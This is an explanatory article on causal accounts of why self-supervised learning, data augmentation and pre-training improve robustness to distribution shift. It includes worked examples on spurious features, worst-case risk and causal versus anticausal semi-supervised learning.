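# Causal explanations of self-supervised learning, data augmentation and pre-training

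## Causal models, changing data and the training methods in question

Machine learning fits a model to examples so that it can handle new cases. The standard theory gives grounds to expect good results only when the new cases come from the same probability distribution as the examples. In practice they often don't, because cameras, hospitals and seasons differ, and a model that did well on its own test data can do badly under new conditions. Models often perform better under such changes if they have also been trained on unlabelled data, altered copies of the examples, or a very broad collection of material that has little to do with the task.

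Researchers disagree about why self-supervised learning, data augmentation and pre-training help. One explanation is that every photograph has many causes, and the helpful methods expose a learner to changes in the irrelevant ones while the process that matters stays the same. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) proposed this explanation for several standard techniques. Other explanations make no causal assumptions. Comparing them requires a few causal terms, and a thought experiment about cows introduces most of them.

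### Cows, camels and camera traps

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine training a neural network to tell pictures of cows from pictures of camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, an accident of how people collected the pictures. The network reduces its training error with a simple rule (green scenery means cow, beige scenery means camel), then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. The landscape is a *spurious feature*, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data through a link that need not hold elsewhere. If 80% of the cows in this batch of pictures stand in pastures, and 90% do in a second batch from another country, the link is strong in both batches but varies in strength. This variation suggests that the link has little to do with what makes an animal a cow. Each batch comes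 from a different *environment*, a set of conditions under which someone collects data.

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) offers one explanation for why a network would rely on the background when the animal is the better guide, using artificial data generated by a known process. Each example has one of the four pairings of animal and background, with probabilities that vary by environment, and the background signal is a hundred times as large as the animal signal. A classifier can reach zero error from the animal alone, but only by putting large weights on a faint signal, so the background is easier to use.

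Some evidence supports the story. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through a commercial recognition service. The service returned "cow" with 99% confidence for a cow in a pasture, but its top five labels for two pictures of cows on a beach included "beach" and not "cow". The work has no camels, although retellings sometimes add them. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), for example, describes Beery and colleagues as having trained a network to tell cows from camels.

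Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs from camera traps (fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or movement) at ten locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19.06% of new photographs from those locations and 41.04% of photographs from nine other locations in the region, which had the same kinds of animal in similar overall proportions. Cropping each photograph to the animal reduced the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the second was still more than double the first. The scenery is therefore probably only part of the problem, though cropped photographs still include a little of it. Lighting and camera type also vary between locations.

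### Graphs and structural causal models

A *causal graph* has a node for every variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Suppose that a photographer first picks an animal, then goes to a place where animals of that kind usually stand, and then takes the picture. The graph has arrows from animal to landscape, from animal to picture, and from landscape to picture. A *structural causal model* adds the working parts. In the definition that Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, give, each variable Xᵢ gets its value from its direct causes PAᵢ (its "parents" in the graph) and a noise term Uᵢ of its own:

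Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

For the photographer this comes to three assignments:

- animal := f₁(U₁)
- landscape := f₂(animal, U₂)
- picture := f₃(animal, landscape, U₃)

The first noise term randomly selects cow or camel, the second determines whether this particular cow is on grass, and the third covers pose, light and camera grain. The sign ":=" means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so the line can't be reversed like an ordinary equation. The graph must contain no loops, and in the usual version the noise terms are statistically independent of one another. Independence is a strong requirement because it amounts to assuming that no common cause is missing. An unlisted factor that affected both the animal and the landscape would make U₁ and U₂ dependent.

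The photographer's story is itself an assumption. Animal and landscape would also be correlated if the landscape determined which animals live there, or if the region determined both. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that whenever two variables are statistically dependent, either one causes the other or something else causes both. No amount of observational data on the two variables is enough to identify the right explanation without further assumptions.

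Images pose a further difficulty because, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, causal relations hold between the things in front of the camera and hardly between pixels. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) likewise finds causal assumptions more plausible for the hidden variables behind an image than for the image itself. A learner gets the image and sometimes a label, but never the landscape as a separate variable, which it would have to recover.

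### Interventions and counterfactuals

An *intervention* sets a variable or replaces its mechanism, and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(...) for interventions. Under do(landscape := sand), the second of the photographer's assignments becomes "landscape := sand", the arrow from animal to landscape disappears, and the other two assignments stay the same.

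Putting every animal on sand differs from selecting the pictures that already show sand. Suppose cows and camels are equally common and each stands on its usual ground 80% of the time. Cows then appear in 20% of the pictures with sand, but they would appear in 50% if somebody put every animal on sand. A classifier that uses only the landscape is right 80% of the time before this intervention and 50% after it. The difference depends on the direction of the arrow in the graph. If the arrow ran from landscape to animal, spreading sand would change which animals turned up, and cows would appear in 20% of the sand pictures with or without the intervention.

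A *soft* intervention changes the function or the noise in an assignment instead of fixing a variable's value. Schölkopf and colleagues model environments as such interventions on one or several variables or mechanisms. The second country, where 90% of the cows stand on grass, is then the first country with a different rule for landscapes. Such a change can happen without anyone making it on purpose. No predictor works well under arbitrary changes to everything, so the permitted changes must be limited. Arjovsky and colleagues mainly require that the average value of the target, given its direct causes, stays the same. A predictor can then be judged by how badly it does under the worst permitted intervention.

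A *counterfactual* describes what one particular observation would have been if some variable had been different and everything not affected by that variable had stayed the same. For a photograph of a cow, that means the same cow in the same pose and the same evening light, but on sand. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen show the calculation on a model with two equations, X := U₁ and Y := 3X + U₂, where both noise terms follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In their example, we observe X = 2 and Y = 6.5 and want to know what Y would have been if X had been 1.

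1. Work back to the noise in this case: U₁ = 2, and U₂ = 6.5 − 6 = 0.5.
2. Replace the assignment for X with X := 1.
3. Run the model forward with the old noise: Y = 3 + 0.5 = 3.5.

A plain intervention do(X := 1) uses fresh noise, so Y would follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1. A graph with conditional probabilities is enough for interventions, but the first step of the counterfactual needs the functions. No one can check the counterfactual answer because the alternative never happened, so some critics call counterfactuals unscientific.

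### The independent mechanisms principle

When the noise terms are independent, the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | PA₁) × … × P(Xₙ | PAₙ)

Each factor is a *mechanism*, the process that produces a variable from its direct causes. In the photographer example, the factors are P(animal), P(landscape | animal) and P(picture | animal, landscape). Other factorizations are also valid, such as one that starts from the picture and works back to the animal, but their factors need not match any real process.

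The *independent mechanisms principle* is an assumption about how the causal factors relate to each other, and it has two parts:

- **No influence.** Changing one mechanism does not change the others.
- **No information.** Knowing some of the mechanisms reveals nothing about another.

One way to make the second part exact is to define independence through compression. Two mechanisms are independent if knowing the shortest description of one does not help to shorten the description of the other. Unlike the first part, this condition is meaningful even for a single dataset in which nothing has changed, and arguments about the value of unlabelled data depend on it.

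The standard example uses two datasets, one from Austria and one from Switzerland, that list the altitude and average temperature of weather stations. Altitude affects temperature. The distribution of altitudes, P(altitude), will differ between the datasets because the two countries have stations at different heights. P(temperature | altitude) should be nearly the same in both, since it reflects how air behaves, and air behaves the same way in both countries. P(altitude | temperature) depends on both the physics and where the stations are, so there is no reason to expect it to be the same in both.

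The rule for guessing altitude from temperature can change even when the physics stays the same. Suppose that in two countries temperature falls by 1 degree per 100 metres of altitude, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree. In the flat country, where station heights have a standard deviation of 100 metres, the best straight-line guess puts a station 50 metres higher for every degree it is colder. In the mountainous country, where station heights have a standard deviation of 500 metres, the figure is about 96 metres.

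In real data, other causes can vary along with the one being studied. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) uses German weather stations between 0 and 2,960 metres, where temperature drops by roughly 1 degree per 100 metres. Altitude clearly affects temperature and not the reverse, since a balloon can lift a thermometer into colder air, but heating a town does not raise it. However, Germany's mountains are all in the south, so latitude varies with altitude. In a country with its mountains in the north, P(temperature | altitude) could differ even if the physical processes were the same. The conditional therefore carries over only to the extent that the model includes the other relevant causes, such as latitude.

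Mechanisms can be independent even when the variables they produce are statistically dependent. Altitude and temperature are strongly dependent, but the principle can still hold for the mechanisms behind them. Cows and pastures are also dependent in photographs, but the photographer could change her habits without changing the cows or the camera's optics. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of forks and knives, which tend to appear together in pictures. A learner restricted to statistically independent factors would have trouble representing the fork and the knife separately, even though anyone can pick up one and leave the other.

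The principle can fail. *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) gives the example of the Beuchet chair, two separate objects that look like one chair from a single vantage point. An object and the viewer's position are normally independent, and perception goes wrong when someone arranges one to depend on the other. A virtual-reality headset creates this dependence continuously by redrawing the scene as the head moves. Design and evolution can tune the parts of a system to one another, so the principle is better treated as a reasonable default than as a law.

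The *sparse mechanism shift hypothesis* is a further conjecture that builds on this. It holds that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in one or a few mechanisms, while the rest stay the same. For example, when the share of cows on grass rises from 80% to 90%, only P(landscape | animal) changes in the causal factorization. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of a finger that moves and makes a cube fall. Little changes in a description based on the positions of the finger and cube, but many pixels change. A change of lighting may alter every pixel in the image. Because the hypothesis puts no figures on "small" or "usually", it is more a guide for building models than a claim that one experiment could refute.

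### The training methods

In supervised learning, every training example has a label, such as the name of the animal in a picture. *Semi-supervised learning* learns the same task from both labelled examples and extra unlabelled inputs. For example, sorting camera-trap photographs by hand is slow, so biologists might label a few thousand and train the learner on these and the remaining hundreds of thousands of unlabelled photographs.

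*Self-supervised learning* makes its targets from the data themselves, so it can start with no human labels at all. It comes in two main kinds. Predictive methods hide part of an example and train the model to fill it in. Next-word prediction, the example in *Bridging Brain with Foundation Models through Self-Supervised Learning* (2025), is how GPT models learn from text during pre-training; the language model BERT fills in masked words, and masked autoencoders do the same with missing patches of an image. (Names vary. *Machine Learning* (2025) calls methods that reconstruct their own input "autoassociative".)

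*Contrastive learning* trains a network to give similar representations to two *views* of the same example, such as two differently cropped and recoloured copies of one photograph, and dissimilar representations to views of different photographs. A representation is the list of numbers the network produces from an input. *High-Performance Self-Supervised Learning by Joint Training of Flow Matching* (2025) names SimCLR as a representative contrastive method.

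*Data augmentation* adds altered copies of the training examples and usually keeps their labels, since a mirror image of a cow still shows a cow. *Pre-training* means training a model on one large body of data before the task of interest, and *fine-tuning* means continuing the training on data for that task. These two terms specify only the order of training, so pre-training may or may not use labels, for example. A common approach is self-supervised pre-training on a large unlabelled collection followed by fine-tuning on a few labelled examples, which together are a form of semi-supervised learning. *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) cites a version of SimCLR that did well with this approach.

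The camera-trap classifier used several of these methods. Beery and colleagues started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned it on their own pictures with random crops, horizontal flips and colour distortion. Its error still more than doubled at new locations. All their classifiers had the same pre-training, so the experiment cannot show how much worse a network would have done without it.

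## The claim that these methods approximate training on interventions

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, a measure of how wrong a prediction is, on examples from one distribution. Schölkopf and colleagues start from what a predictor should minimize if conditions are going to change, and interpret pre-training, augmentation and self-supervision as rough ways of minimizing that quantity.

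### The worst-case risk

Let g be a predictor that guesses a label Y from an input X. Fix a causal graph and a list of permitted interventions, and let 𝒫 be the set of distributions that these interventions can produce. The *worst-case risk* of g is the highest expected loss it has under any of them:

R(g) = max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[loss(Y, g(X))]

Nobody has data from every distribution in 𝒫, so the learner uses a smaller collection of environments and looks for the predictor that minimizes the highest average loss in any one of them. If the collection leaves out some of 𝒫, the additional error can be arbitrarily large.

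An example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

- X₁ := noise with variance σ²
- Y := X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ := Y + noise with variance 1

When σ² is 10, the best prediction of Y is X₁/11 + 10X₂/11, because X₂ is nearly a copy of Y. If an intervention sets X₂ to a million, the prediction jumps to about 909,000 but Y doesn't change. If interventions may set X₁ and X₂ to anything, the only linear predictor with a finite worst-case risk is X₁, the cause of Y. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) shows more generally that the causal coefficients of a linear model minimize the worst-case squared error over a suitable set of environments.

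If the cow classifier could use only causes of the label, it would have no features to use, because in the photographer's model the animal causes the picture. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) proves that a predictor may also use effects of the label, as long as no permitted intervention changes those effects directly or through another variable. Adding them does not raise the expected loss in any environment. The animal's shape qualifies if changing the landscape does not affect it.

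### How each method is said to approximate it

Minimizing the worst-case risk directly requires writing down a causal model and its permitted interventions. The techniques that Schölkopf and colleagues discuss mostly avoid this.

Pre-training on a broad collection adds examples from other distributions. A large enough collection will include images of cows on beaches, in barns and in snow, as if someone had intervened on the landscape many times. Training still minimizes average error, so Schölkopf and colleagues expect better results under new conditions only if the collection is diverse enough to carry information about the other distributions in 𝒫.

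Data augmentation simulates interventions by rotating an image, flipping it or moving it a few pixels. Choosing these alterations in effect specifies which interventions the model should withstand. Training then samples from them and minimizes the mean loss, whereas the original problem is to minimize the maximum loss.

Self-supervised learning has the weakest connection to interventions. Schölkopf and colleagues say that it teaches the learner about P(X), the distribution of the inputs, and that models pre-trained this way need only a few labels. This is an argument about needing fewer labels, and it involves no interventions. An accurate model of P(X) would reproduce the correlation between cows and grass along with everything else in the pictures. Their only suggestion here is that the independent mechanisms principle might help automate the design of training tasks.

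Schölkopf and von Kügelgen later made the link more precise for contrastive learning. They treat two views of a photograph as counterfactuals that share the same *content* (the hidden factors that augmentation leaves unchanged) but differ in *style* (the factors it may change). But the interventions in this version come from the augmentation, so the argument does not extend to next-word prediction.

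Adversarial training minimizes the maximum loss over small changes to each input by training on the most damaging ones. These are changes an attacker would make, rather than ones a new camera or season would cause.

More recently, *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) restates the idea for foundation models, which are large models pre-trained for many uses. It argues that interventions on the pre-training data make the stable mechanisms statistically identifiable and weaken spurious links. Its examples are deliberate measures, such as generating counterfactual data, so its claim is narrower than the claim that a huge dataset is enough on its own.

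### Four premises

The argument depends on four premises:

1. The data come from separable mechanisms.
2. The changes that a model meets after deployment are interventions of a limited kind.
3. The training method samples enough of those interventions.
4. The mechanism linking the relevant factors to the label stays fixed.

Separability fails if changing one mechanism also changes another, and a missing common cause can make a proposed set of mechanisms wrong. Kühne and colleagues encountered the second problem with a light tunnel, a laboratory device with adjustable lamps and several light sensors. A graph based on the published information about the device implies that the infrared sensors are independent of each other once the lamp settings are known. Tests on the training data rejected this independence in most environments, and they suspect a hidden cause such as background light. Since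 a graph of even this small device failed such tests, there is little reason to trust an untested causal graph for millions of photographs.

Changes after deployment may fall outside the permitted kind, for example when a park replaces its ordinary cameras with thermal ones. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) shows that a predictor optimized for the wrong set of interventions may do worse on the real test data than the plain causal function, which assumes no limits on the interventions.

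Sampling fails most obviously when the alterations miss the spurious feature. For example, flipping a photograph of a cow on grass leaves the grass in the picture. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) prove in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* that, for a linear model, harmless alterations bring the fitted predictor closer to the causal one only if they disturb spurious features. Some interventions are also impossible to sample in advance. Kühne and colleagues imagine an insurer that predicts claims from a car's safety features and its colour. Customers who look up quotes can switch to a colour with a lower premium without changing their real risk. They switch in response to the insurer's formula, so the data used to fit the formula contain no examples of this behaviour.

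The fixed mechanism would change if, say, a new team of annotators counted water buffalo as cows. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024), which is about applying estimated effects to new settings, notes that the distribution of Y given X often shifts in real applications. This is weaker evidence against a fixed mechanism than it seems, because X normally includes spurious features. When photographers change their habits, P(animal | picture) changes even if cows look the same. The premise concerns only the relevant factors, so it is hard to test without first knowing what they are.

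### Cows and camels in numbers

Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and a classifier can use two clues, shape and landscape, to tell them apart. Shape agrees with the label in 80% of images and landscape in 95%. The two clues are independent given the label.

Landscape is right and shape is wrong in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of all images, while shape is right and landscape is wrong in 0.80 × 0.05 = 4%. The best classifier therefore always follows landscape and is right 95% of the time. If new photographers reverse the pattern, so that landscape agrees with the label in only 5% of images, the same classifier is right 5% of the time. A classifier that followed shape would be right 80% of the time in both cases.

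Now augment the data by pasting a fraction r of the animals onto a landscape chosen by a coin toss. Landscape agrees with the label in half of the altered images, so its agreement over the whole training set is

(1 − r) × 0.95 + r × 0.5 = 0.95 − 0.45r

This drops below 0.80 once r exceeds one third, and from then on the best classifier follows shape.

| Fraction r altered | Landscape agreement in training | Best classifier follows | Accuracy, original pattern | Accuracy, reversed pattern |
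|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | landscape | 95% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 86% | landscape | 95% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 72.5% | shape | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 50% | shape | 80% | 80% |

Altering a fifth of the images has no effect, and altering all of them has no more effect than altering half. The classifier switches abruptly because each clue has only two values; with graded clues, the weight on landscape would fall gradually. The switch lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points on images that follow the original pattern. The calculation also assumes the best possible classifier, so a real network might rely on landscape for longer if that clue is easier to learn.

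### When an average can replace the worst case

Augmentation in this example minimizes only an average, yet above one third it produces the classifier with the lowest worst-case risk. If the original and reversed patterns are mixed in equal parts, landscape agrees with the label half the time and is useless, so no classifier can average more than 80% accuracy over the two patterns. A classifier's worst accuracy cannot be higher than its average, so it cannot exceed 80% either. A classifier that follows shape reaches this limit, with 80% accuracy on both patterns.

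The most harmful intervention does not have to appear in training. For squared error, *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) shows that the worst case occurs when the changed mechanism becomes deterministic. In the landscape classifier's worst case, every cow is on sand and every camel is on grass, so the classifier scores zero. Random landscapes never produce that full pattern, but they contain enough mismatched pairs to make landscape the weaker clue.

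Kühne and colleagues prove more generally that relying on the stable features is optimal in the worst case under two conditions. The first is that the permitted interventions include one that replaces the changeable effects of the label with independent noise. The second, a condition on the causal graph, is roughly that the changeable features do not affect other useful effects of the label. Photographs could easily violate the second condition, since a camel's outline is harder to see against sand. In a counterexample with the same structure, a clue matches the label perfectly under one value of the changeable feature and is sometimes wrong under the other. Discarding everything that the intervention affects reduces prediction to chance, while keeping the clue gives a lower error in every environment.

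An average can be a poor substitute because it gives too little weight to the harmful interventions. If one in ten future environments has the reversed pattern, the landscape classifier averages 86% and beats the shape classifier, although it scores 5% in the reversed environments. The shape classifier has the better average only when more than one environment in six is reversed.

Whether an average accuracy of 86% makes up for an occasional 5% depends on the use. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) consider optimizing for the worst case too cautious for many purposes. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, they propose choosing a share of environments and minimizing the loss that the predictor does not exceed in that share. If one environment in ten is reversed, a required share of 90% favours landscape and 95% favours shape.

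Minimizing the worst-case loss across training environments does not help if the environments are too alike. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under technical conditions, the solution also minimizes a weighted average of the environments' losses, at least to first order. Their Colored MNIST experiment, which uses images of handwritten digits, illustrates the problem. Shape matches the label 75% of the time. Colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. A classifier that uses only colour therefore beats one that uses only shape even in the worst training environment, but is only 10% accurate in the test environment. If the two training environments are equally large, randomly recolouring 30% of their pooled images would be enough to make shape the better predictor.

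The calculations also assume that a classifier cannot tell altered images from originals. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations*, tested a case where the two were easy to tell apart. They tied the colours of handwritten digits to the ten digit categories in training, assigned colours at random in the test, and added the uncoloured originals to the training data. Ordinary training on both sets gave 13.3% test accuracy, barely above chance. Wang and colleagues suspect that the network memorized the colours. It could classify the coloured digits by colour and the rest by shape without losing training accuracy. Random recolouring would have prevented this. Adding a penalty for giving different outputs for the two versions of a digit raised test accuracy to 96.9%.

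The penalty also improved accuracy in a less artificial test, which used photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Wang and colleagues trained on three of these styles, using a generative network to convert training images from one style to another, and tested on the fourth. Average accuracy over the four possible tests was 85.5% in an earlier benchmark without converted images, 85.7% with ordinary training on them, and 88.4% when training also penalized the largest difference between an image and its converted versions.

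## Why the benefit of unlabelled data depends on causal direction

An augmented image keeps its label, so it gives the learner another pair of input and label, whereas an unlabelled image gives only the input. More unlabelled images improve the learner's estimate of P(X), the distribution of inputs, but the task is to estimate P(Y | X), the probability of each label for a given input. Unlabelled images can help with that only if P(X) carries information about P(Y | X). Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) argued in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that this depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input.

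### Causal and anticausal prediction

*Causal prediction* means predicting an effect from its cause. If X causes Y, the joint distribution splits into P(X) and the mechanism P(Y | X), and under the independent mechanisms principle neither contains information about the other. The learner is trying to estimate P(Y | X), so a better estimate of P(X) from unlabelled data doesn't help. Schölkopf and colleagues call semi-supervised learning "pointless" in this case.

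*Anticausal prediction* means predicting a cause from its effect. Someone decides to write a 7, for example, and this decision causes the pen strokes from which a classifier has to recover the digit. Here Y causes X, the mechanisms are P(Y) and P(X | Y), and the learner's target follows from Bayes' rule:

P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) P(Y) / P(X)

P(X) is the sum of P(X | Y) P(Y) over all labels. When Y causes X, the mechanisms P(Y) and P(X | Y) determine both P(X) and P(Y | X), so these two distributions usually share information. Unlabelled inputs can therefore help predict Y, though they are not guaranteed to.

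Suppose two species of beetle are equally common. A body measurement follows a normal distribution with mean −2 in one species and 2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A large unlabelled sample has two humps. A learner that knows the general shape of the distributions can find both humps and put the boundary between them at 0 without labels, but it can't tell which hump belongs to which species. Using one labelled beetle to match the humps to the species has a 2.3% chance of error, and a majority vote of three reduces the chance to 0.15%. If the match is correct, the classifier misidentifies 2.3% of new beetles, which is the lowest possible rate. A learner with one labelled beetle of each species and no unlabelled ones might put the boundary halfway between their measurements. This boundary would typically be off by about 0.7, and an error of that size raises the misidentification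 rate to about 5%.

Now suppose that a university gives a grant to every applicant whose test score is above a cutoff, and that it chose the cutoff before anyone applied. The score causes the decision. Even if the scores have the same two humps as the beetles, they would have looked the same whatever the cutoff was, so even a million scores without decisions give no evidence about where it is. Labelled cases narrow it down, because the cutoff must lie between the highest score among rejected applicants and the lowest among successful ones. The unlabelled scores show how many applicants fall into this gap, but not where in the gap the cutoff is.

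Geiger and Kern (2025), in *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning*, prove a general version of this. Let θ stand for the unknown parameters of the cause's distribution and ψ for those of the mechanism. D is the labelled data and U is a set of causes without their effects. If the learner's initial beliefs about θ and ψ are independent, its beliefs after seeing all the data are

p(θ, ψ | D, U) = p(θ | D, U) × p(ψ | D)

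U appears only in the factor for θ, so the learner believes the same about the mechanism with or without the unlabelled data.

### Clusters and rates

Semi-supervised learning methods commonly rely on one of two assumptions. The *cluster assumption* holds that inputs in the same cluster have the same label. *Low-density separation* holds that the boundary between classes runs through a region with few inputs. As Schölkopf and colleagues point out, both assumptions link P(X) to P(Y | X), a link that the independent mechanisms principle rules out in causal prediction. Both work for the beetles. For the grants, a method using either one would put the cutoff in the valley between the two humps, regardless of where the university had set it.

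They can also fail in anticausal prediction. If the two species had means of −0.5 and 0.5, the humps would merge into one with its peak at 0. The best boundary would still be 0, but beetles would be most common there, so low-density separation would push the learner away from it. *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption* (von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work showing that the cluster assumption can reduce accuracy even when the data come from two normal distributions.

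Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning*, calculated how quickly a learner improves in each direction. Their measure is the excess risk, the expected loss beyond that of the best possible predictor. With m labelled and n unlabelled examples from the same distribution, it shrinks in proportion to

- k/m if X causes Y, where k is the number of values that X can take
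- (k′ + 1)/(m + n) if Y causes X, where k′ is the number of possible labels

Adding 9,900 unlabelled examples to 100 labelled ones divides the second expression by 100 and leaves the first unchanged. In anticausal prediction, an unlabelled example is therefore worth as much as a labelled one, up to a constant factor. This is true only if the distribution of inputs determines all the parameters. Some mixtures of yes-or-no variables fail this condition, and mixtures of normal distributions meet it only up to a swap of the labels. This is why the beetle learner needed a few labelled examples to tell which label belonged to which hump.

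### The 2012 comparison of datasets

Schölkopf and colleagues ran no new experiments. They took results from three earlier studies and sorted the datasets by causal direction.

One study compared 11 semi-supervised methods with two ordinary classifiers on eight benchmark datasets, using 100 labelled examples. Unlabelled data helped on most of the datasets that Schölkopf and colleagues later classed as anticausal or confounded (the input and label share a hidden cause). Only one dataset was causal, and unlabelled data gave no significant improvement on it. The semi-supervised methods were also not extensions of the ordinary classifiers, so differences between the algorithms may have affected the comparison.

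Another study made a cleaner comparison by testing six classifiers with and without self-training on 26 datasets from the public UCI repository. In self-training, a classifier labels the unlabelled examples and then trains on those labels. Self-training reduced the error on several anticausal or confounded datasets but did not significantly reduce it on the three causal ones.

The remaining study covered regression, where the target is a number. Of its 31 datasets, Schölkopf and colleagues classed seven as anticausal and nine as causal. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156) and made little difference on most of the causal ones (p = 0.6523). The anticausal p-value is the smallest that a two-sided version of this test can give with seven datasets. The causal result is weaker evidence, because a test on nine datasets can easily miss a modest benefit.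 Neither test compares the two groups directly.

Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that their sorting was subjective. They classed a dataset as causal if they believed the dependence came mainly from the inputs causing the label, and set aside those they couldn't decide on. In the regression study they did this before their analysis, which reduces the risk of bias. For classification, they grouped confounded datasets with anticausal ones because a hidden common cause can also create a link between P(X) and P(Y | X). This grouping follows from the theory, but it leaves few datasets for which the theory predicts no benefit.

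### Inputs that include both causes and effects

Most of these datasets have many inputs, and some of the inputs may be causes of the label while others are effects. von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2019), in *Semi-Generative Modelling*, give the example of predicting a disease from risk factors, such as smoking, and from symptoms. If C stands for the causes of the label and E for its effects, the best prediction is

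P(Y | C, E) = P(Y | C) P(E | Y, C) / P(E | C)

P(C) does not appear, so knowing how many people smoke does not help to diagnose a patient whose smoking habits are already known. P(E | C), the distribution of symptoms for each combination of risk factors, does appear, and we can estimate it from unlabelled records. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' analysis, this conditional distribution contains everything useful that unlabelled data can provide. Suppose one of the effects is a blood test result that nearly always agrees with the true diagnosis. Records of smoking and test results are then almost as good as records of smoking and diagnoses. The unlabelled records can even come from a region where more people smoke, as long as the disease develops and produces its effects in the same way there.

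This leads to the *conditional cluster assumption*, that cases have the same label if they are in the same cluster of effects *given* their causes. Suppose that a risk factor is close to either −4 or 4, and that a symptom is half the risk factor in healthy people and minus half of it in sick people. Healthy people are then near (−4, −2) and (4, 2), and sick people near (−4, 2) and (4, −2). An ordinary clustering method with two clusters would separate people with a low risk factor from people with a high one. Each cluster would be half healthy and half sick, so the clusters would be useless for diagnosis. A method that fits two lines relating the symptom to the risk factor would separate the healthy from the sick.

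von Kügelgen and colleagues built such a method. It fits one curve per class to the labelled cases, gives a label to the unlabelled case that lies closest to either curve, refits the curves and repeats until every case has a label. They tested it on three artificial and two medical datasets, with 10 or 20 labelled cases and 200 unlabelled ones. It was the only semi-supervised method to beat logistic regression, a standard classifier trained on the labelled cases alone, on all five. Accuracy rose from 62.6% to 65.9% for diabetes and from 52.6% to 71.9% for heart disease.

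The evidence that causal structure made the difference is mixed. As von Kügelgen and colleagues expected, accuracy fell when they swapped the causes and effects. But a standard semi-supervised method that ignores causal structure reached 74.6% on heart disease, while two of their other causal methods reached 51.8%. This was probably because those methods assumed the wrong shape for the distributions.

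Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models*, extend the approach to graphs that also include other causes of the label's effects, such as pollen, which makes healthy people cough too. They fit a model that follows the graph to labelled and unlabelled data, then use the model to generate artificial labelled examples for training a classifier. In their experiments on simulated and real data, this method outperformed the ones they compared it with. Like the earlier method, it requires knowing which inputs are causes and which are effects.

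### Evidence from language

In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) applied the argument to text. They determined the causal direction mostly from the order in which people produced the data. People write a summary after the article and diagram the grammar of a sentence (*parsing*) after someone writes it, so both are causal prediction tasks. A reviewer has an opinion before writing a review, so inferring the opinion from the review is anticausal. Question answering can be either, depending on how people built the dataset. For SQuAD, annotators wrote questions to fit selected passages, whereas for Natural Questions, they found answers to existing search queries.

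These categories are open to dispute. The 2021 paper simply classed sentiment analysis as anticausal, but Jin (2024) has a chapter in *Causality for Natural Language Processing* on which way causation runs in that task.

It is also uncertain whether the independent mechanisms principle applies to language, since the usual argument for it concerns physical processes. Jin and colleagues tested this through compression. If the principle holds, describing the original text first and then its translation should take no more bits than starting with the translation. They estimated both lengths with neural networks for six collections in which they knew the language of the original:

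| Original → translation | Original first (kilobits) | Translation first (kilobits) | Agrees with the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → Spanish | 2,080 | 2,427 | yes |
| Spanish → English | 3,403 | 3,590 | yes |
| English → French | 524 | 590 | yes |
| French → English | 759 | 703 | no |
| Spanish → French | 759 | 811 | yes |
| French → Spanish | 721 | 761 | yes |

Five of the six comparisons agree. If each were a coin toss, at least five would agree 11% of the time, so this is only mild support. Jin and colleagues knew of no reliable way to test the differences for significance. They suggest the exception may be due to the small amount of data or to confounding, since the two texts share grammar and meaning.

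They controlled the causal direction in another experiment by inventing a language. They encrypted English sentences by replacing each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, and then damaged the text that they had chosen as the effect by masking, moving and inserting some words or characters. A network learned to translate between the two, with or without additional training in repairing damaged text. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with the correct text on a scale from 0 to 100:

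| Cause → effect | Prediction | Score from paired text only | Gain from the additional training |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → cipher | causal | 19.20 | +1.84 |
| English → cipher | anticausal | 7.75 | +38.02 |
| Cipher → English | causal | 17.08 | +4.05 |
| Cipher → English | anticausal | 7.97 | +38.01 |

The gains are in the predicted order, but the design probably exaggerates the difference. In the anticausal task, the network turns damaged text into clean text, which is much like its additional training. In the causal task, it has to reproduce random damage, which no model can predict. Both causal scores are about 21, which may be close to the highest possible score.

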